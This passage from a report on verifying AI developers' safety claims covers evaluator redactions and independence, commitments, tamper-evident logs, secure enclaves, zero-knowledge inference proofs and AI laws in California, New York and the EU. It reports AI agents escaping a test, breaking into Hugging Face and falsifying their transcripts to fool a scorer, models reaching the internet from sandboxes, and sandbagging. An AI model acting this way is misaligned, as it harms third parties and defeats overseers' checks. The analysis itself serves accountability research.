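A redaction statement also depends on what the evaluator considers important. In the four-company exercise, METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not identify every removal. In November, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

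A redaction statement also does not cover evidence that the evaluator never received. If a company refuses to share its internal forecasts, it has nothing about them to redact from the report. Evaluators could fill this gap by publishing a list of refused requests, described as specifically as their agreement with the company allows. If the list showed that a company had refused ten of 50 requests, and all ten were about the same model, readers would have good reason to ask about that model.

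### Who should interpret the evidence

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers need the evidence itself. Cotra says that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Companies report scores on tests of their models' behaviour, for example, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

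If that is right, an evaluator who calls a company's claim "verified" may give a false sense of precision. Cotra would rather have evaluators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for many kinds of evidence to test them. Other scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could read the evidence and reach their own conclusions on difficult questions.

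Cotra expects three benefits from publishing evidence. Companies could learn enough about one another's safety methods to try them, which is difficult to do through private exchanges for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from faster development, could help set standards. Readers could also tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

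Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible because evaluators have limited time and companies have trade secrets to protect. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR described its methods but did not publish the prompts or code it used in its analysis.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should see more than the public does, because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

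The two positions overlap because Anthropic wants evaluators to share some evidence and Cotra accepts some redaction. They disagree mainly about who should interpret evidence that experts could read in different ways. Anthropic's approach leaves much of that interpretation to the evaluator, while Cotra wants outside scientists to be able to do it too.

The case for redaction also depends on what a competitor would learn. A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents could help rivals make their own agents safer, which Cotra wants, but an account of how AI made a particular kind of experiment much faster could help them speed up the research that worries METR. The best evidence of how much AI accelerates research may be close to instructions for achieving that acceleration. Anthropic's argument seems strongest for that kind of detail, and weak for the uncertainty around an estimate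 or a miscounted survey answer.

A company can also show the redacted evidence to more people without publishing it. Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. If a second team read the same evidence and independently reached the same conclusion, readers would depend less on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress should demand to see the full version. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

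### Evaluators who need to be invited back

An evaluator that a company can send away has a reason to be polite. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account, for several reasons:

- Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR discloses both facts itself.
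- METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal.
- Some of METR's funding came from a programme that received money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

These objections vary in strength. The argument about funding is partly speculative, as Gyges admits, and METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it is unlikely to need any company's money to survive. The number of staff limits how much METR can examine but does not bias its findings. Its social ties are a real conflict of interest, and financial auditors with comparable ties might have to withdraw.

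The risk of losing access seems the most serious problem, because METR has said its relationships with companies affect its decisions. METR has worked with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which have all given it access and free use of models, and few other companies could replace them.

A simple calculation shows how such dependence affects the weight of a verdict. Suppose an evaluator's private evidence looks reassuring 95% of the time when a safety claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false. If the evaluator always reports honestly, a reassuring verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which moves an undecided reader from 50% to 95% confidence. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the evaluator would publish a reassuring verdict whatever the evidence showed. The ratio becomes

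(0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) ≈ 6.6

and the reader should stop at 87%. Better access cannot fully make up for this. Even if the private evidence were perfect, the ratio could not exceed 1 / 0.1 = 10.

A critical verdict is just as strong evidence when the evaluator leans towards the company. Such an evaluator publishes one only after seeing worrying evidence, so the ratio against the claim is still 19 to 1. This is a reason to take METR's criticisms of Anthropic at close to face value and to be more cautious about its reassurances. For example, METR's finding that the public August wording was too confident is more credible because METR had reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

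In May, METR said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which counts against the suggestion that METR publishes only what companies want to read. Anthropic gave it much deeper access three months later. This is some evidence that criticism does not automatically end the relationship, but it does not show how a company would respond to a finding that could delay an important launch.

Anthropic's newer terms remove one form of pressure. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what the six evaluators publish, though EconoTimes notes the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

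Gyges would go further and give an auditor powers it could enforce under a legal agreement. A more modest step would be a fixed term for the evaluator, which the company could end early only for a serious breach of confidentiality. The evaluator could then publish an unwelcome finding without losing access to the company's records.

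## Cryptographic and hardware evidence

Readers of a redacted report have to trust an evaluator who saw the missing evidence. Sometimes a company can instead use cryptography to prove a claim about secret data to people who never see the data. The claim has to be precise enough to express as a calculation, so a company could prove that a particular set of weights produced an answer, but not that the model is safe.

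### Fingerprints and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, while changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, so the code can be used as a fingerprint for the file.

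A hash also hides the file, but only if the file is hard to guess. Suppose a developer wants to fix the pass mark for a hacking test in advance without telling anyone what it is. If it publishes the hash of the pass mark, an outsider can hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The developer therefore adds a long random number r and publishes

C = H(pass mark, r)

where H is the hash function. After the test, it reveals the pass mark and r, and anyone can recalculate C. This C is a commitment. It does not give the pass mark away early, and the developer cannot find a different pass mark and random number that produce the same C.

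A commitment can show readers of a system card that the developer did not choose the pass mark after seeing the score, but only if readers can see every commitment the developer made. Otherwise, the developer could commit to ten different pass marks and open only the most flattering one. Showing readers every commitment requires a log that the developer cannot secretly edit.

### Logs that show later edits

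In a chained log, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone changes entry 400 in a hash-chained log of 1,000 entries, its hash changes, and so do the 600 after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the old final hash can detect the change. If nobody outside the company has a copy, the company can edit the entry and recalculate the rest in seconds, so it needs to send the latest hash to an outsider regularly. If it does so every hour, it has at most an hour after writing an entry to change it undetected.

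Such a log is useful for the procedure claim. If a company adds a fingerprint of its test results to the log before launch, anyone who later sees the results can confirm that they existed by then. A company that ran the tests a month late cannot backdate the entry.

Chaining protects an entry only once it is in the log, so it does not expose entries that were false from the start or events that nobody recorded. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own transcripts. If they had done so before the software hashed those entries, a chained log would have preserved the false versions.

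### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. Outsiders can check what is running inside it through attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about its software:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software, from the start-up code to the application.
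2. The chip signs these hashes with a secret key that its maker controls access to.
3. The outsider checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those of software they have already inspected.
4. If everything matches, the outsider sends encrypted data that only the enclave can decrypt.

Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that public logs can keep these certificates, so an auditor can later check which code ran on a given day.

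An enclave can also run a whole safety test, using the evaluator's questions and the developer's weights without showing either party the other's secret. The enclave can then sign a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the weights, questions and scoring code. Readers of this attestable audit can confirm which test produced the score without seeing the questions or the weights.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for working with private data, tried the approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe this very small pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for a secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for a confidential test. A researcher wrote the test code using fake versions of the model and data, and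 each organisation approved the code before the real GPT-2 and dataset rows entered the enclave. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and getting people to agree on what to run took far longer.

The first such test with real secrets took place this year. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outsiders had tested one of Google DeepMind's Gemini Flash Lite models in an enclave. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, reports that the auditing nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each ran an evaluation, and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), AVERI's prompts covered dangers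 such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and came from a reserve set that no model had processed before.

That test needed only one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest models run on many chips at once, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Keeping both sides' secrets also does not establish that the tested model is the one in the public product. To check this, an evaluator who cannot see the weights needs a fingerprint of them to compare with a fingerprint of the public product's weights.

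### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation requires trust in the hardware that signs it. A chip maker that misused its keys, or a thief who stole them, could falsely certify that a piece of software was running. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that users have to trust the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and can use only chips that support attestation. Under a treaty, a government might reasonably distrust keys held by a company in a rival country.

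Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways. Some attacks recover data that a program leaves behind in the processor's internal memory. Others infer secrets from indirect signals such as timing, or disturb the chip to cause errors that the attacker can exploit. Makers can fix known flaws, but an attacker who extracted a signing key before the fix may still be able to forge statements until the maker cancels the key.

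Physical access makes some of these attacks easier, and the company under audit often owns the machine. An evaluator therefore has to worry about an owner with time, equipment and a motive, rather than the stranger in the data centre who worries an ordinary cloud customer. In the Gemini test, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, although Intel and Nvidia made the protected hardware. Using a third party's data centre would reduce this risk.

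Data can also leak from software outside the enclave. Miller reports that the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. This suggests that an enclave alone is not enough to keep prompts secret, though it does not show that an enclave failed.

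### Proving something without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben puts the balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1/2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

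Random challenges also make large calculations cheap to check. Most of the work in running a language model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recalculating the product in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A verifier can instead choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and check whether

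A × (B × r) = C × r

which takes only three million. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because r would have to cancel the mistake by chance.

Proof systems combine many checks like this one. The company first commits to its numbers, so it cannot change them to suit the challenge, and random masking stops the checks from revealing the numbers. Software usually calculates the challenge from a hash of the commitments, so nobody has to send it. Anyone can then check the finished proof without contacting the company.

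### The identity claim from start to finish

With these tools, a developer could support the claim that it serves the model evaluators tested:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, C, to the model's weights.
2. An evaluator tests the model. Each answer comes with a proof that the weights behind C produced it, and the evaluator's report gives C.
3. After launch, a customer sends a prompt and receives an answer with a proof of the same kind.
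4. The customer's software checks the proof and confirms that its C matches the one in the report.

If the proof system is sound, the customer can conclude that the tested weights produced this answer, without seeing the weights or trusting the developer. For that one answer, the identity claim is very nearly verifiable in the strict sense. The statistical tests that outsiders use now can only compare patterns across many answers. An enclave would replace the proof with a signed fingerprint of the weights, and the customer would also have to trust the hardware.

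One customer's proof is not evidence about what other customers receive. To provide that evidence without proving every answer, the developer could commit to each answer as it sends it and later prove a random sample that an auditor chooses. If the developer had used a cheaper model for 1% of answers, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The auditor would need to count any refusal to provide a proof as a failed check.

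The weights are only part of the product. If the company switches off a filter for one customer, as in the earlier example, 20 times as many harmful requests may succeed while every proof remains valid. Song's design would therefore also commit the provider to its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing words.

### FlashProve and its rivals

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider could commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for such proofs that it built with outside researchers. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public Meta model with 400 billion parameters.

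Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A company that proved ten million answers a day would need a new commitment every day or two, and customers would need some assurance that each one used the tested weights.

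Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only proof for Llama 4 Maverick before FlashProve took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). FlashProve processes about 17 tokens a second for a single request and 111 in batches of 24, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. A single request of the maximum length therefore takes about a minute.

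That is a huge improvement, but proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. At the lower figure, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to total chip time, and proving every answer would multiply it by 73. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from an enclave at under 5%.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival to FlashProve, explains how much a FlashProve proof covers. By default, the proof checks only one token, the model's top choice for what comes next. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choices that models normally make among possible next words, and a reply that the provider cut short would pass as a complete, shorter one.

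| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Three Qwen models, about 30 billion parameters each |
| Longest request tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof checks | One token by default | Every token in the reply, including random choices |
| Proving time compared with normal use | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | About 110–500 MB |
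| Time to check a proof | 17–21 seconds | 19–56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two teams measured proving time against different baselines, so those figures are only roughly comparable. Solberg recommends Sable for public models, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Proofs for small models can be much smaller. *NanoZK* (2026) reports a total of about 83 KB for a 12-layer model. Its method can hide the user's prompt from an auditor, but not from the provider, which needs it to respond.

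A more serious problem is that FlashProve and Sable both prove the computation of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use arithmetic whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. FlashProve's version had a different top choice for the next token than the standard model at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. A company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and evaluators would have to test that same version.

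Song's system instead checks random samples of the original calculation and allows for rounding. But at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

Bugs are probably a bigger risk than weaknesses in the mathematics. The calculated chance of a false Sable proof passing is negligible, about 1 in 2^103. But if there is one chance in 1,000 that a dishonest company knows of a bug that lets it forge proofs, a proof that passes cannot have a likelihood ratio above 1,000. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the main properties of their protocol. Pogorelec notes that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code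 all match, and Anthropic itself calls the release "intermediate progress".

### What a valid proof leaves open

All these tools show that a stated computation ran on stated inputs, not that the inputs were well chosen. If a developer proves that its model failed all fifty tasks in a hacking test, readers know that it failed but not why. The tasks may have been impossible, the testers may have made little effort, or the model may have been sandbagging, which would not invalidate the proof.

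A proof does remove the possibility that the developer invented the result. Take the earlier test, with pass rates of 90% for a safe model and 20% for an unsafe one, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer would report a pass whatever happened. The likelihood ratio of a reported pass is

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) = 3.25

which moves an undecided reader to 76% confidence that the model is safe. A proof that the pass really happened restores the earlier figures of 4.5 and 82%. Going beyond that would take a better test or different evidence. The developer could still run the test ten times and prove only the one pass, so readers also need a log of every attempt.

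### Proof of training and unregistered chips

The completeness claim is harder to support, because a company that hides a model will not publish a commitment to it. Verifiers can instead try to account for all the company's computing. They would need proof of training, which is evidence that a training run with the declared data and amount of computing produced a particular model.

One way to check a training run is to repeat part of it. The company commits to its data, code and starting weights, and logs a fingerprint of the weights at regular intervals. A verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for them and compares the results. If the run has 1,000 intervals and the company falsified 20 of them, repeating 100 gives an 88% chance of including at least one false interval, with a tenth of the original computation. Rounding differences may prevent an exact match, so the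 verifier has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest company could exploit. Repeating the training also requires access to the data and weights, perhaps inside an enclave.

A zero-knowledge proof would keep the data and weights secret but could require an enormous amount of computation. If proving training had the same overhead as FlashProve, a three-month run would take about 18 years to prove on the same chips. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say that no technical method for verifying training exists yet, so rules based on the amount of computation used in training rely on companies' own reports. They note that recent studies describe zero-knowledge proofs as promising but currently impractical for the largest models.

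A protected counter in each chip could help measure the total by recording how much work the chip does and signing the figure. Signed figures would be harder to falsify than company records and could support the highest assurance level. Verifiers would then compare them with the proven training runs and customer requests. Proofs of the declared work are not enough by themselves. Song says that a proof from his own system shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which chip performed it.

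Neither the proofs nor the counters cover chips that the company never registered. Suppose it owns 12,000 chips and registers 10,000. It accounts for every operation on the registered chips, all its proofs are valid, and the verifier sees the same evidence as if the other 2,000 chips did not exist. If each of those 2,000 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they can do about 1.2 × 10^25 in six months, enough for a large secret training run.

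Verifiers therefore have to find the chips by other means, such as sales records and inspections. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed shut. Better tools could let registered data centres reopen for permitted work, but inspectors would still have to look for unregistered ones.

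## What laws and agreements make checkable

A law can make a company hand over records it could otherwise keep private, let officials test its models, or punish it for false statements. American state laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents, and give officials no right to test a model. The European Union's rules let officials test models, while the agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September leaves the checking to auditors the companies hire.

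### California's SB 53

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

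A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An attack that shut down one hospital might not qualify, so a company could comply fully without addressing every cyberattack that most people would call serious.

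The law helps most with the procedure claim. A company that ignores its own framework can now be fined, whereas before it would only have broken a voluntary promise. In February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. The state's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. An outside group could make the allegation because the law requires the framework to be public, but only the Attorney General can bring a case under the law.

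Companies can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A company could therefore loosen a rule on Monday, launch a model on Tuesday and publish the new rule four weeks later. Readers would eventually see both versions, but to judge the launch they would also need proof of when the company made the change. A commitment in a tamper-evident log could provide that proof.

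Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. This description resembles an evaluator's redaction statement, but the company writes it and nobody else has to confirm that the missing material was unimportant.

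Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Developers submit these summaries confidentially through the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. They give officials some evidence about models the public has never heard of. But the law doesn't require developers to list their internal models, and a developer that never assessed a model would have no summary of it to send.

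*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) on how to implement the law, describes an approach that trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims. The statute relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they claim. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no power to test a model or inspect a company. The Attorney General could obtain internal documents in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to sue. Singer and colleagues accept that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

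### Why a serious incident may not count

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
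- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count during a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company. Losing control of a model counts under the third category only if somebody is hurt, and a break-in that costs the victim a few million dollars is far below the second category's threshold.

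The fourth category requires no injury, but it has three other conditions. First, the model must have deceived its own developer, but the agents seem mainly to have been trying to fool an automatic scorer. Second, the deception must have occurred outside a test designed to produce it. This condition may have been met, because OpenAI was testing hacking, which is arguably different from testing whether agents would deceive OpenAI. Third, the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The company judges this first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn that the question arose.

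At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and the outside investigators it had invited.

The narrow definition was deliberate: an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists, among changes to the bill, limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". There is a reasonable case for this limit, because companies test models partly to provoke bad behaviour safely, and officials who received a report of every strange result would struggle to find the important ones. But an agent that attacks a real company has gone beyond the test. A definition that covered any unauthorised access to systems outside the test would exclude most of the unimportant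 results and still include an event like this one.

OpenAI itself seems to want a stronger law. The company had opposed SB 53 before it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his broader earlier bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

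The definition will also affect the state's statistics. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. If officials judge these as they judged the Hugging Face attack, the first report could count none of them. A total of zero would then be almost no evidence that models stay inside their test environments.

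### Whistleblowers and false statements

Employees can tell officials about incidents that a company decides not to report, but SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who schedules work on the company's chips and notices an undeclared training run might well not be covered.

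The engineer still has some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. The gap is widest when a danger breaks no rule, because a member of the safety team is still protected for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, while the engineer may not be.

The law gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done about the report. The law protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not mention journalists or outside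 evaluators.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The word "misleading" matters because selective disclosure often consists of true statements. For example, a company that ran a test ten times and reported only the one pass might have misled its readers. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which seems fair because an honest company can be wrong about its own model.

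The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold for counting as large, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. A developer that earned $10 million by hiding a bad result would still be $9 million ahead after paying a single maximum fine. Several violations could add up, and damage to the developer's reputation might cost more than the fines. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for them.

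### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final law is closer to California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments removed the independent audit, which could have been the law's most useful check. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the December version as requiring an annual independent audit, with a published summary, and giving state officials access to unredacted safety protocols. The final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires no audit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the maximum fines fell to a tenth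 of their original size, and are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Most of what remains copies California, including the definition of a critical safety incident. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not be reportable in New York either. There are still some differences:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred |
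| Timing of summaries on internal use | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
| Register of large developers | None | Companies must file a statement with the state, which publishes a list of those that have |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Power to add reporting duties | Limited | A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules |

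The office's power to write rules may prove the most important. For example, the office can consider requiring more information after an incident, which would help an official work out what happened without waiting for a company to invite investigators, though it still has no express power to test a model.

Illinois went further in July with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement does not start until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits.

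An annual audit would make the procedure claim much easier to check, because someone outside the company would have to look at its records even if nobody had complained. It would help less with the other claims, because a compliance audit does not necessarily include new tests of what a model can do.

### When companies decide whether a law applies to them

New York City has more experience requiring published audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

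The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that broadly means the tool's output counts for more than any other factor or can override a human's decision. Usually only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give the output, and an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to say so.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not calculate a compliance rate because they did not know how many of the employers the law covered. Eighteen audits would mean that 90% complied if the law covered 20 of them, but only 9% if it covered 200. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the absence of an audit does not show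 whether an employer broke the law.

A later official review suggests that much non-compliance went unnoticed. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received very few, which is unsurprising because rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved.

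Prominent AI developers such as OpenAI and Google have less room to declare themselves exempt, because they are widely known to train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. A less prominent company near the threshold of 10^26 operations could more easily decide that it was just below, and outsiders could not check its training records. SB 53 reflects this difficulty by directing California's Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. New York State's public list of developers will also help, because anyone will be able to ask why a company isn't on it.

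The hiring law is a closer comparison for incidents. Each developer decides for itself whether an event meets the definition, and it doesn't have to explain why it rejected one. Requiring companies to log the events they considered and rejected, and to show officials the log on request, would make those decisions checkable with little extra work.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator stronger powers than any American state has. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

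Providers must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. They have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must notify the Commission of such a model within two weeks, test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

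A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the time of release, a report on each model. The report gives the company's reasons and evidence for considering the risks acceptable. The AI Office generally receives these documents without redactions. The public gets summaries only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

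The Code also expects companies to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. Companies could abuse the second exception by offering terms that evaluators are unlikely to accept. But they have to justify the absence of outside evaluators in the model report, so the AI Office can at least challenge their reasons.

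The Code's incident reporting rules are also broader than California's. Deadlines depend on the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one was injured. The attack on Hugging Face could plausibly have qualified, at least through the agents that ran on a publicly available model.

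Companies can decline to sign. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still binds them, but they have to show the AI Office by other means that they comply.

Two articles of the Act then let the AI Office check what companies tell it:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
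2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and the Commission can require access through the model's ordinary software interface or by other technical means, including source code.

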